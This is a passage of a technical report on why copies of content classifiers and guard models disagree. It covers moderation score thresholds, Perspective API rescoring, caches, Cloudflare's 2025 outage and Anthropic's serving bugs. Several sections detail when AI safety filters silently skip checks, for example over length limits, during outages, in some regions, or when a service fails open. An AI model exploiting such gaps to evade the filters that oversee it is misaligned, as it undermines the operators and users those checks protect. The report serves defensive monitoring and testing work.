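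Those results would fit a threshold of 0.50, but OpenAI does not publish its thresholds. In the forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer reports that the service flagged an image for violence at a score of 0.35. Two products that receive this same response from the same model can therefore disagree, because one that uses its own threshold of 0.50 would let the image pass and one that follows the flag would not.

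Preprocessing is also hidden. The guide limits image files to 20 MB but does not explain how the service resizes them or handles long text. In the thread, another user believes that the service scores text in chunks and keeps the highest scores, but nobody from OpenAI confirms this there. If it is true, a local classifier that processes the whole message at once computes its scores differently.

OpenAI's June 2026 document reports tests of the model's quality, but they date from the model's release and do not cover newer datasets. For text, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) ranges from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, where 1 is perfect. AUPRC depends only on how the model ranks inputs, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. A developer therefore can't use these figures to choose a threshold or predict whether an old one will suit a new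 model. OpenAI also warns that the model may be biased towards certain demographic attributes.

### What calibration preserves

When OpenAI introduced the model in 2024, it described the scores as calibrated, meaning that they represent the probability of a violation. About 60 of every 100 messages that score 0.60 should then be violations. OpenAI told developers that thresholds set on one model "should work very similarly" on later ones because the scores were calibrated. In the accompanying blog post, *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), it said the scores would be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models". Yet in November 2026 OpenAI still warned in its guide that policies built on the scores may need recalibration.

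The promise and the warning are compatible, because calibration describes groups of messages and a verdict concerns one message. In this invented example, model A has learned only to notice violent words, and model B has learned only to notice whether the writer is addressing the person threatened:

| Type of message | Messages | Violations | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Violent word, addressed to the person** | 100 | 90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
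| **Violent word, not addressed** | 100 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| **No violent word, addressed** | 100 | 30 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| **Neither** | 100 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Model A gives 200 messages a score of 0.60, and 120 (60%) are violations. It gives the other 200 a score of 0.20, and 40 (20%) are violations. The same is true of model B, so both are perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 0.50, each flags 200 messages, 120 of which are violations. However, they disagree on the 200 messages in the two middle rows, a flip rate of 50%. For example, the message about the brother and the cake contains "kill" but is not addressed to the brother, so A flags it and B does not.

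A team that chose a threshold of 0.50 to review anything more likely than not to be a violation could keep that threshold when moving from A to B. The number of messages sent to reviewers would also stay the same. But calibration doesn't guarantee the same verdict on the same message, which a team may need, for example, to handle an appeal.

Calibration also depends on the mix of content. Jigsaw, a Google unit, normalized the scores of its older service, Perspective API, on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, as Hartmann and colleagues point out. If *p* is a correct probability for such a dataset and *r* is the share of toxic texts on a real platform, the probability on that platform, *p′*, is given by:

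$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{r}{1-r}$$

If the score is 0.80 and 5% of a platform's texts are toxic, the right-hand side is 4 × 0.053 = 0.21, so *p′* is about 0.17. This assumes that the platform's toxic and harmless texts otherwise resemble those in the dataset.

OpenAI's promise remains untested until it releases a calibrated successor. The 2024 switch is a poor test because calibration was new at the time, but it does show how far scores can move. A forum user posted both models' scores for one input under OpenAI's announcement:

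| Category | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| **Harassment** | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| **Hate** | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| **Violence** | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| **Graphic violence** | 0.46 | 0.18 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the old model would flag only violence of these four categories, and the new one would also flag harassment and hate. The user got the old scores by leaving the model's name out of the request, although OpenAI's reference page listed the new model as the default. At that time, two applications could have received different models because only one of them specified a model in its request.

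### How Perspective's scores moved

Perspective API offers a longer record of what happens when an operator replaces a model. Since 2017 it has scored the toxicity of texts from 0 to 1, free of charge, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Its operator, Jigsaw, retrained the model repeatedly. Customers could not request an earlier version, and Jigsaw said it could not announce every update.

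*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) used Perspective to rescore texts that already had published Perspective scores. The first texts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web, each split into a prompt and a continuation. Researchers give the prompts to language models and use Perspective to score what the models write.

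The published scores dated from 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored the prompts in February 2023, the number scoring above 0.5 fell by 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676 (the paper's text gives 49%). Around 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so about 10% of the prompts flipped. Unlike the flips in Rane's converted image models, these barely cancelled out, so a count of flagged texts would have revealed the change.

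Many of the flips involved large changes in score. The score for "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for the opening of a sentence about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. In the other direction, a prompt containing "bullshitters" rose from 0.10 to 0.78. The newer scores are clearly better in these cases, but Jigsaw's improvements to its service made the old scores useless for comparison with new ones.

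The update also changed the rankings in HELM, a Stanford benchmark that compared 37 language models. In April 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored the text these models had already generated. The share of toxic text changed for only 13 models, but 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd (1st is the least toxic) as its share fell from 0.107 to 0.090. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, dropped three places even though its share stayed at 0.101. The least toxic models hardly moved. HELM had been running for only about six months, but its operators had scored models as they added them, so the original table mixed results from different versions of Perspective.

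Research on making language models less toxic had the same problem. UDDIA, a method published only a few months earlier, had an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%, a measure based on the most toxic of 25 continuations for each prompt. This fell to 23.6% on re-scoring. The UDDIA paper had compared its own new scores with old scores for rival methods, taken from an earlier paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored all the methods together, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to its rivals than it had in the published comparison.

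These results are strong evidence that the service changed, because the texts were identical. If a service has adjustable settings, customers have to rule out their own configuration first. Lee (2026), an LG employee, reported to Microsoft in *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* that Azure's filter now let through, with a "low" rating, Korean requests it had once blocked as highly violent. One was a request for the latest IT news. Lee asked whether the model had changed. Microsoft's support staff supplied filter settings that blocked the requests again, and Lee confirmed that this resolved the case, but the staff did not say in their published reply whether the model had changed.

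### The end of Perspective

Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers customers no direct help with moving to another service. Pozzobon and colleagues advised researchers to re-score old and new texts together whenever they compare results, which will be impossible with Perspective after it closes.

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study the service. They have published its scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets to preserve some of its output. The archive contains identifiers rather than texts, so anyone who wants to compare a local replacement with these scores needs the original texts to still be available. The archive can't supply a score for a new text or show what an earlier version of the model would have returned. Jigsaw would have to release the old models for that, as Hartmann and colleagues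 have asked.

For new projects, they recommend models with downloadable weights and clear version numbers. A team that keeps the weights can run the same model in ten years, which no hosted service guarantees. The team would also have to keep the policy prompt, the preprocessing code and the serving software, or it could have the kinds of divergence found among the copies of Llama Guard.

### When a hosted service gives no verdict

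Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text. Hartmann and colleagues say its published documentation did not mention this limit. A customer who submitted a longer post received an ordinary score based only on the opening. If a local classifier read the whole post and gave a different result, the disagreement would look like a difference between models.

Model Armor, Google Cloud's service for screening prompts and responses, now indicates when a filter has found no problem in a text that exceeds its token limit. The limit is 10,000 tokens for most filters. According to Google Cloud, a filter that finds nothing returns EXECUTION_SKIPPED for a text over the limit and NO_MATCH_FOUND for one within it. A filter that finds a problem returns MATCH_FOUND whatever the length. In June 2025, Google Cloud's documentation said that exceeding the limit made detection less accurate "but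 no error is returned".

The newer result helps only if the application checks for it, because a program that blocks only MATCH_FOUND will treat a skipped check as a pass. Coverage also depends on how the text arrives, because Model Armor has no token limit in its real-time streaming mode. A harmless text of 12,000 tokens could get a verdict in streaming mode and EXECUTION_SKIPPED in buffered mode. Google Cloud's interface has a separate field that shows whether all, some or none of the filters ran, and a program needs to read it alongside the overall match result.

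Microsoft's *Content Safety Service* limits a text request to 10,000 characters in the 2023 version of the interface. Customers have to split anything longer, and a threat that falls across a cut may look harmless in both pieces. The actual limit may also differ from the documented one. In *Groundedness Detection Character Limit Documentation/API Discrepancy*, J C (2025) reports that a Microsoft feature that checks whether an answer is supported by its sources returned "true" at 750 characters and "false" at 751, although the documented limit was 7,500. It returned an error only at 7,501 characters. This is one user's report about an early version of a different kind of check, but it shows how a service can return what looks like a real verdict when the text has exceeded a length limit.

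Hosted services usually still score text in unsupported languages, but less reliably. Microsoft trained and tested its text filters on eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others. Korean is not among the eight, which might help explain why the filter once blocked Lee's request for IT news. Scores can also differ between officially supported languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

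During an outage, the operator has to choose between blocking requests it can't check and letting them through. If Microsoft's filter for Azure OpenAI is down or too slow, the request "still completes without content filtering", according to the company's *Content filtering overview*. The response has the HTTP code 200, which normally means success, and the text can end with the same "stop" or "length" marker as a filtered answer. The only sign that the filter didn't run is an error message in the "content_filter_results" field.

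Even a program that checks this field could miss the error. In *GPT-4 content_filter_error*, a developer posted a response from January 2024 in which the message "The contents are not filtered" appeared in a field called "content_filter_result", while the documented field, "content_filter_results", was empty. This is a single old example, and Microsoft may have fixed the mismatch since.

Letting requests through when the filter fails can be reasonable. A chatbot's own training may stop it from giving a harmful answer, and a company may not want a failed filter to shut down a customer-service line. The case is weaker for a children's app, where a short interruption would do less harm than an unchecked answer. Microsoft's default lets requests through, so a developer who wants to block unchecked answers has to make the application check for the error and hold the answer back.

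Whether a request is checked can also depend on location. Google's platform for building AI agents skips Model Armor and continues when the service is unreachable, has an error or isn't available in the region. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* states that this can expose unscreened prompts and responses. Some of Google's MCP servers, which connect AI agents to outside tools and data, also skip the check if Model Armor isn't available in the request's jurisdiction, so the same request may be checked in one country but not in another. Google Cloud states that these servers write no error or log entry when they skip the check.

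## Safe Browsing and Cloudflare: data files that differ between copies

Copies of a classifier can also disagree because of data that their operator updates separately from the model, such as a list of known offenders or a settings file. The two cases here come from outside content moderation. Google Safe Browsing checks web addresses against lists of dangerous sites. Cloudflare's bot detector estimates whether a person or a program sent a request to a website.

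### Chrome's local list

Until 2024, Google Chrome's default mode first checked each address against a list of unsafe sites stored on the device. According to Google's *Real-time, privacy-preserving URL protection* (2024), Chrome updated this list every 30 to 60 minutes, but most unsafe sites existed for less than 10 minutes. The list was also growing too fast for some devices to store or keep up to date.

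Suppose Google lists a site the moment it appears and the site lasts 10 minutes. A device that updates every 30 minutes has a one-in-three chance of receiving the list while the site is up. If it updates every 60 minutes, the chance is one in six.

In March 2024, Google began checking addresses against the list on its servers in real time. Li and Bawa (2024), in *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome*, expected this to block 25% more phishing attempts. If that forecast is right and the new check also blocks everything the old one did, the old check missed one in five of the attempts the new one blocks. That is less than the sites' short lives might suggest, perhaps because longer-lived sites receive most of the visits. Neither announcement gives a measured result.

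To keep the web address private, Chrome converts it into a 32-byte hash, a code calculated from the text, and sends only the first 4 bytes. The request goes through a server run by another company, Fastly, which hides the user's IP address from Google. Google's server returns the full hash of every unsafe address whose hash starts with those 4 bytes, and Chrome checks for a match on the user's device.

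Rijo (2026), in *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users*, reports that in October 2026 Google also moved its Gemini-based scam detection from the device to its servers. The change applies only to users who have turned on Enhanced Protection, a stronger mode that sends Google more data.

### When Chrome still relies on local data

Chrome keeps two caches to avoid asking the server about every page. The global cache lists addresses that are probably safe, and Chrome checks these only against the local list of unsafe sites. If criminals took over a trusted site, Chrome could therefore miss it until the next update. The local cache holds the server's earlier answers, which Chrome reuses until they expire.

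Chrome temporarily goes back to the local list if several requests to the server fail in a row or if a company network blocks Fastly's server. Google's *How Chrome Safe Browsing keeps your browsing data private* adds that Incognito mode, which doesn't save browsing history, may also use the local list. A new scam site could then trigger a warning in an ordinary window but not in an Incognito window on the same phone. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google is bringing Chrome's real-time scam protection to Incognito and Guest modes* that Google is working on a change but has not confirmed a release date.

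Google also publishes the procedure for other software that uses Safe Browsing. In Google's *Real Time Mode*, a check returns SAFE, UNSAFE or UNSURE. A server error produces UNSURE, and the software then checks the local list. That list contains only 4-byte prefixes, so the software must send the server a request to confirm any match. If that request also fails, the procedure in *Local List Mode* returns SAFE. During a complete outage, an address on the unsafe list therefore passes unless the cache still holds an earlier UNSAFE answer.

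One argument for this choice is that different addresses can share a prefix. There are about 4.3 billion possible 4-byte prefixes. If a list contained 4.3 million of them, about 1 in 1,000 harmless hashes would match by chance, and blocking every match would cause many false alarms. But during an outage, the application receives SAFE for a listed address, just as it does for an address the server has cleared, so the two cases look the same in its records.

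### Caching verdicts safely

Safe Browsing's cached answers expire after a time that depends on the answer. In Google's example for an older version of the service, software can reuse an "unsafe" answer for 5 minutes and a "safe" one for an hour. The limit for "unsafe" answers is usually short so that Google can correct false alarms quickly. The longer limit for "safe" answers reduces traffic, but if Google lists a page as unsafe one minute after the software stores a "safe" answer, the software can keep treating the page as safe for another 59 minutes.

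Guard models can have caches too. NVIDIA's *Memory Model Cache* describes one in NeMo Guardrails, a library that adds safety checks to chatbots. The library replaces each run of spaces or line breaks in a prompt with a single space, hashes the result and stores the guard model's answer under that hash. If a later prompt produces the same hash, the library returns the stored answer without running the guard model. When the cache is full, the library removes the least frequently used entry. NVIDIA does not describe an expiry time.

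NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.llm.cache.utils* documents the function that creates the cache key, which takes only the prompt and a whitespace setting. If the prompt includes the policy text, changing the policy changes the key, but updating the model doesn't. NeMo Guardrails keeps a separate cache for each configured model, which doesn't help if an operator replaces the weights under the same model name.

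Restarting the library empties its cache, so a team that restarts it after every model update avoids the problem. But in NVIDIA's example, the guard models run as separate services, and a team could update one while the library keeps running. For systems with many servers, NVIDIA suggests a shared store such as Redis. Its entries would survive a restart, which improves speed but also lets old verdicts last longer.

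In this invented example, the message is "Your parcel is on hold, pay the $2 fee here", a common type of scam. The hosted copy stores verdicts under a hash of the text and never deletes them, while the phone copy has no cache. Both copies use a threshold of 0.50.

| | Model on both copies | Score if the model runs | Phone verdict | Hosted verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Monday** | Version 1 | 0.35 | Not flagged | Not flagged, then stored |
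| **Wednesday** | Version 2 | 0.92 | Flagged | Not flagged, from the cache |

The team has updated both copies correctly, but the hosted copy still returns version 1's verdict. Tests with new messages would not reveal the fault, because those messages aren't in the cache. If the cache removed entries by a rule like NVIDIA's, a popular scam would also stay in it longest.

To prevent this, the cache key must include the model version, policy, threshold and preprocessing as well as the content. With the version in the key, Wednesday's lookup finds nothing and the model runs. A cache that stores scores instead of verdicts can leave the threshold out of the key if the application applies the current threshold each time. The safest way to account for preprocessing is to hash the exact input the model receives. NeMo Guardrails gives the same key to two messages that differ only in line breaks, although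 the model might score them differently.

Entries must also expire, because a key covers only the changes the team knows about. If a hosted service replaces the model behind an alias, the version name in the key stays the same. With a 24-hour limit, the old verdict would last at most a day after the change. The limit has to run from when the model produced the verdict, because if it restarted with every use, the verdict on a popular message might never expire.

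Caching can also hide flips from a parity test. If a team sends the same probe set every week, a deployment with a cache may return last week's verdicts, so the test should bypass the cache or start with an empty one. A second run with the cache on would show the verdicts users receive.

### How Cloudflare's feature file exceeded its limit

Cloudflare handles web traffic for its customers' sites and filters out attacks. Its bot detector includes a machine-learning model that scores each request from 1 to 99. Cloudflare's *Glossary* classes requests that score from 1 to 29 as likely automated. Customers write their own rules for using the scores, such as blocking every request below 30.

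The model needs a feature file, which lists the request traits the model uses. A database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent it to all its machines so that the detector could respond quickly to new bots. A change elsewhere in the database corrupted the file (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*).

At 11:05 UTC that day, engineers changed the database's permissions to let users see the structure of some underlying tables. The query that built the feature file looked up a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying the database. After the change, it returned columns from the underlying tables as well as the original set, which added duplicate features to the file.

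The detector normally used about 60 features, and its software reserved memory for up to 200. The new file exceeded that limit, so the number of features must have more than tripled. Prince describes the file as having doubled in size, which would give only about 120 features, and the post-mortem does not explain the difference.

Cloudflare was applying the permission change to the database gradually, so at first each five-minute run produced a good or a bad file depending on which part of the database handled the query. The network kept recovering and failing again, which led engineers to suspect an attack. Once every part of the database had the change, every new file was bad.

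### The same file in two proxies

At the time, Cloudflare was moving customers to a new proxy, the software that receives and forwards their traffic. Both the old and new proxies received the same oversized file.

The new proxy crashed when it tried to load the file, and visitors whose requests needed the bot detector got an error page. The old proxy kept running but gave every request a bot score of 0, so customers' blocking rules could no longer separate bots from people.

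Cloudflare's *Bot scores* lists 0 as "not computed", but a rule that compares numbers treats it as lower than 1. The effect therefore depended on how the customer had written the rule, as these invented examples show:

| Rule | Effect when every score is 0 |
|---|---|
| **Block scores below 30** | Blocks everyone |
| **Block scores from 1 to 29** | Blocks nobody, including bots |
| **No rule based on bot scores** | No change |

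Prince reports that customers who blocked bots would have seen many false positives (the first effect) and that those who did not use the scores saw no impact (the third). The second effect follows from the numbers. Customers would have found it the hardest to notice because no legitimate visitor would have complained.

Prince's text puts the start of the failures at 11:20, while the timeline gives 11:28. Engineers stopped producing new files at 14:24 and restored an earlier file across the network by 14:30. Most traffic then flowed normally, and all services had recovered by 17:06. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company's plan to prevent further outages, gives the duration as about two hours and ten minutes. That is an hour less than the time from 11:20 to 14:30, so it may be an arithmetic error.

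### Fixes and a second outage

After the outage, Prince announced that Cloudflare would check its own configuration files as carefully as data from customers. It would also add more global switches for turning features off, stop error reports from overwhelming its machines, and review how each part of the proxy handles errors. *Code Orange* added a plan to release configuration changes gradually. Cloudflare already released software in stages, starting with its own employees' traffic, but configuration changes reached the whole network within seconds.

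Before this work was finished, a second outage affected about 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic for 25 minutes on 5 December. Cloudflare (2025) traced it to a change that turned off an internal testing tool. This time the old proxy returned errors because of a years-old bug, and the new proxy handled the change correctly. The November outage therefore did not show that the old proxy was the safer copy.

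Cloudflare completed the planned fixes in 2026. Its machines now receive new data files in stages, and automatic checks can reverse a release. A machine that can't read a new file keeps using the last good one. If it has no usable file, it lets traffic through. Cloudflare expects that the November file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected the problem.

These fixes reduce the damage from a bad file but also cause some divergence. During a gradual release, machines with the new file may score a request differently from those with the old one. A machine that rejects an update may keep an older file long after the others have updated. Cloudflare can tell these differences from a new fault only if it records which file produced each score.

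### Loud and silent failures

The new proxy failed visibly, and an automated test detected the failure at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors in the timeline. Finding the cause took longer, and engineers were not confident enough to concentrate on restoring an earlier file until 13:37.

The old proxy returned a number for every request and produced no errors, so monitoring that only counted errors would have missed the problem. An alarm for a sudden rise in scores of 0 would have caught it, but only because this fault happened to produce the value that Cloudflare reserves for missing scores. If the file had instead shifted every score by 20 points, no reserved value would have marked the fault.

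A parity check could have caught the silent failure by sending recorded requests to two copies, one with the new file and one with the last good file, and comparing their scores. It would also have caught the loud failure if it counted errors as disagreements, but ordinary error monitoring was enough for that.

Comparing two old proxies that both had the bad file would have shown no difference, because both would have returned 0 for every request. Comparing the old proxy with the new one would also have shown no difference if the test discarded requests that ended in an error, because there would have been no pairs left to compare. A nightly test could have missed an outage that began and ended during the day, so Cloudflare would have needed to test each file before releasing it.

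A guard model can fail in the same two ways. A Cloudflare service screens chatbot traffic with a hosted copy of Llama Guard 3, and customers set each category of harm to "block" or "flag". If the service can't reach the model, it blocks the request when at least one category is set to "block". For customers who use only "flag", the request silently goes through unchecked. Unless their records count unchecked requests separately, an outage will look like a drop in violations.

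## Anthropic's serving faults of 2025 and 2026

In August and early September 2025, three faults made some answers from Claude, a family of chat models, worse without producing error messages. Claude's developer, Anthropic, described them in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Claude models are not safety classifiers, so we can only infer how such faults would affect a guard model served the same way. Anthropic also runs safety classifiers on Claude's traffic (the next section covers a gap in the biology classifiers), but it does not mention them in the postmortem.

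Anthropic offers Claude through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. It runs the models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs because it needs the capacity and geographic spread. To keep the quality of answers the same across platforms, engineers have to check every change to the serving software on each one. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, a competitor, who wondered whether this flexibility was worth the effect on development speed and customers.

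### Short requests on long-context servers

On 5 August, Anthropic's routing software began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Engineers had set up these servers for an upcoming version that could read 1 million tokens at once, and short requests sent there got worse answers, for reasons Anthropic does not explain. The fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change to load balancing sent many more short requests to the same servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

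The routing was "sticky", meaning that a server that had answered one request would probably get the follow-up messages too. Suppose each user sends 20 messages and 0.8% of all messages go to the wrong kind of server. If the software picked a new server for each message, about 15% of users would get at least one bad answer, and few would get more than one. If it kept each user on one server, only 0.8% of users would be affected, but all 20 of their answers could be bad. During this period, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

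Sticky routing could also distort a parity test of a hosted guard model. If 0.8% of requests went to faulty servers, a team that sent 200 probes in separate sessions would have an 80% chance of reaching a faulty server at least once. Sending them all in one session could lower that chance to as little as 0.8%.

The share of requests affected depended heavily on the host:

| | Anthropic's API | Amazon Bedrock | Vertex AI |
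|---|---|---|---|
| **Routing fault, share of Sonnet 4 requests** | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | 0.18% at its peak | Below 0.0004% |
| **Misconfigured TPU servers** | Affected, share not given | Not affected | Not affected |
| **Faulty token selection** | Affected, share not given | Not affected | Not affected |

Anthropic does not say which chips served which host, so the table can't separate the effects of hardware and host configuration. A customer who tested Sonnet 4 on Vertex AI in late August would almost certainly have missed the fault on Anthropic's API.

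The repair also reached the hosts at different times. In a 9 September notice on its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic said the routing fault had been resolved on 4 September. According to the postmortem, engineers only began deploying the fix on 4 September. They finished on Anthropic's own platform and Vertex AI by 16 September, and on Bedrock by 18 September. A customer who resumed testing because of the notice could still have reached an unrepaired server.

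### Wrong tokens from misconfigured servers

On 25 August, Anthropic put a faulty configuration on the TPU servers behind its API. A speed optimization then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. The answer to a question in English might contain the Thai word for "hello", and some generated code had obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change.

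A guard model with the same fault could give different verdicts depending on how the application reads its output. Suppose the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.90 and "safe" 0.08, and the fault moves most of that probability to a Thai character, leaving 0.27 for "unsafe" and 0.024 for "safe". An application that divides the probability of "unsafe" by the total for the two words still gets a score of 0.92 and flags the message. One that compares the raw 0.27 with a threshold of 0.50 lets the message pass. A wrapper like any-guardrail, which passes any message if the model's answer doesn't contain the word "unsafe", also lets it pass if the serving software picks the Thai character.

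### How the most probable token could disappear

The last fault began with an older one, which Anthropic found in December 2024. Its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at a temperature of 0, which should always pick that token. Engineers added a workaround and later traced the cause to a mixture of number formats.

The models calculated next-token probabilities in bf16, but the part of the TPU that processes these numbers works natively in fp32. XLA, the compiler that turns the model's code into instructions for the chip, therefore converted some steps to fp32 by default to save time. Steps that needed to identify the same most probable token were then using numbers of different precision. When their results differed, that token could drop out of the list of candidates.

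Anthropic does not give the arithmetic, but a simplified, invented example shows how this can happen. One step finds the highest probability and stores it in bf16 as a cutoff. The next step keeps every token whose fp32 probability is at or above the cutoff, which should leave only the top token.

| Top token's probability in fp32 | Cutoff in bf16 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **0.6000** | 0.6016 | Dropped |
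| **0.9800** | 0.9805 | Dropped |
| **0.9900** | 0.9883 | Kept |

Whether the token is kept depends on whether bf16 rounds its probability up or down. The token at 0.98 is dropped despite its wide margin, which leaves an empty list, and the output then depends on how the software handles that list. In the experiments of Kasa and colleagues, by contrast, bf16 flipped none of the most confident predictions.

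On 26 August 2025 (25 August elsewhere in the postmortem), Anthropic deployed new code for choosing tokens, which corrected the mismatch. Engineers believed this had fixed the root cause, so they also removed the workaround, which had been hiding a separate bug in an operation called approximate top-k.

Top-k selection finds the *k* most probable tokens. Sorting the whole vocabulary is slow, particularly when the model is spread over dozens of chips, so an approximate method can instead split the list into groups and keep only the largest value in each. With the groups (0.55, 0.30) and (0.10, 0.05), it keeps 0.55 and 0.10 and loses 0.30. It never loses the top token, which is always the largest in its group. Anthropic had accepted the method because its errors should have fallen on unlikely tokens.

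The bug made the operation return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Its behaviour also depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, and reversed the change for that model on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users' complaints matched the symptoms. Engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

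Anthropic then switched to exact top-k, which had a much smaller performance penalty than it once did, and moved more of the calculation to fp32. This fix can change some answers, because Claude normally chooses among the likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to a limit such as 0.99, and the exact method may admit slightly different tokens near that limit. Anthropic suggested that a few customers might want to readjust the limit.

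### Would ordinary software tests have caught it?

InfoQ quotes Mike Hearn, a Hacker News commenter who criticized the apparent lack of unit tests, which check a small piece of code against known correct answers. His criticism is reasonable because the operation had a simple specification. Theorem Labs later generated tests from that specification alone, without using Anthropic's example of the bug, and presented them as a way to catch it, but by then Theorem Labs knew which operation to test.

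A basic unit test might well have missed the bug. Anthropic's example returned the correct result on a CPU, so a test would have had to run on a TPU, with the right batch size and perhaps the right neighbouring operations. Broune, a former software lead for Google's TPUv3 chip, says approximate top-k was new to XLA and had evidently been tested too little. That makes the compiler's developers partly responsible for the gap in testing, although Anthropic chose to use the operation.

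### Why detection took weeks

Anthropic began repairing the routing fault thirty days after the first routing errors. When about 10% of requests returned errors on 16 June 2026, it posted a notice six minutes after the errors began, according to its incident report *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). The routing fault affected a larger share of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, but those requests all still received answers.

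Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, then deployed to a small group of servers or users. None of these steps caught the faults. The evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovers from a single mistake, such as a wrong token early in an answer.

Random variation in test scores can hide a small misrouting fault. Suppose an evaluation uses 500 randomly drawn questions and the model normally answers 80% correctly. The standard error, a measure of how much the score varies by chance, is about 1.8 points. If misrouted requests are answered correctly only 40% of the time, misrouting 0.8% of requests lowers the score by 0.32 points. Two runs would need about 125,000 questions each for a drop that small to equal two standard errors of the difference between their scores. If 16% of requests were misrouted, the score would drop by 6.4 points, which would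 be easy to see, provided that the test requests were routed like everyone else's.

User reports, the other source of evidence, were confusing because the faults overlapped and each produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Some people got bad answers for days while others noticed nothing. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made the failures harder to reproduce. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, because it had no clear way to match reports to recent changes.

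A guard model whose verdict is a single token cannot correct a mistake in later text, as a chat model might. But it would be easier to test, since a team can send it the same messages every day and compare the scores, while a chat model can phrase a good answer in many ways.

### Evaluations on production systems

Anthropic's main remedy for the routing fault was to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. An evaluation sent directly to a healthy server cannot detect that the router is sending requests to the wrong server. Anthropic also developed more sensitive evaluations to distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and added a check for unexpected characters before each deployment. It promised better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy, and asked users to keep sending reports.

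Whether production evaluations catch a fault still depends on how many requests they send and by what route. A test account that stays on one server would miss faults on other servers, as would the single session of 200 probes, and tests through Anthropic's API would provide little evidence about Bedrock. Anthropic has not published how many requests these evaluations use or whether they cover every host.

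### Claude Code in 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic had another set of overlapping faults to explain. This time the API and the model-serving software worked correctly, and the trouble lay in Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces it to three changes:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
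| **Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium** | 4 March | 7 April |
| **Old reasoning deleted from idle sessions, with a bug** | 26 March | 10 April |
| **Length limits added to the system prompt** | 16 April | 20 April |

The first was a deliberate change of the default effort from high to medium. At high effort, Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort slightly lowered quality but greatly shortened delays. Anthropic told users about the change, and most kept the new default, but many complained that the tool had become less intelligent.

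The second change affected how Claude Code handles the model's earlier reasoning, which it normally sends back with each new message. The API caches the processed text to avoid processing it again. The cached copy would be gone after an hour without activity, so engineers decided to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after that long. A bug caused the deletion to repeat on every later turn. Claude kept working but progressively lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and became forgetful and repetitive. The altered requests also no longer matched the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

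The bug got through human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and internal use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle. An unrelated internal experiment made it harder to reproduce, and a change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

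Anthropic added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every conversation, that told Claude to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in most final answers. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss. During the investigation, engineers removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) calls this a 3% drop in quality, which overgeneralizes from one evaluation.

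A parity test on the API would have missed these faults, because the product was sending the same models different instructions, settings and history. The same kind of fault could affect a guard model. For example, a cache bug that removed earlier turns of a conversation would deprive the guard model of context, much as any-guardrail's one-message limit does.

Anthropic responded by having more of its staff use the exact public version. It now runs a broad set of evaluations, separately for each model, whenever the system prompt changes. Changes that might reduce quality also get a longer trial period and a gradual release.

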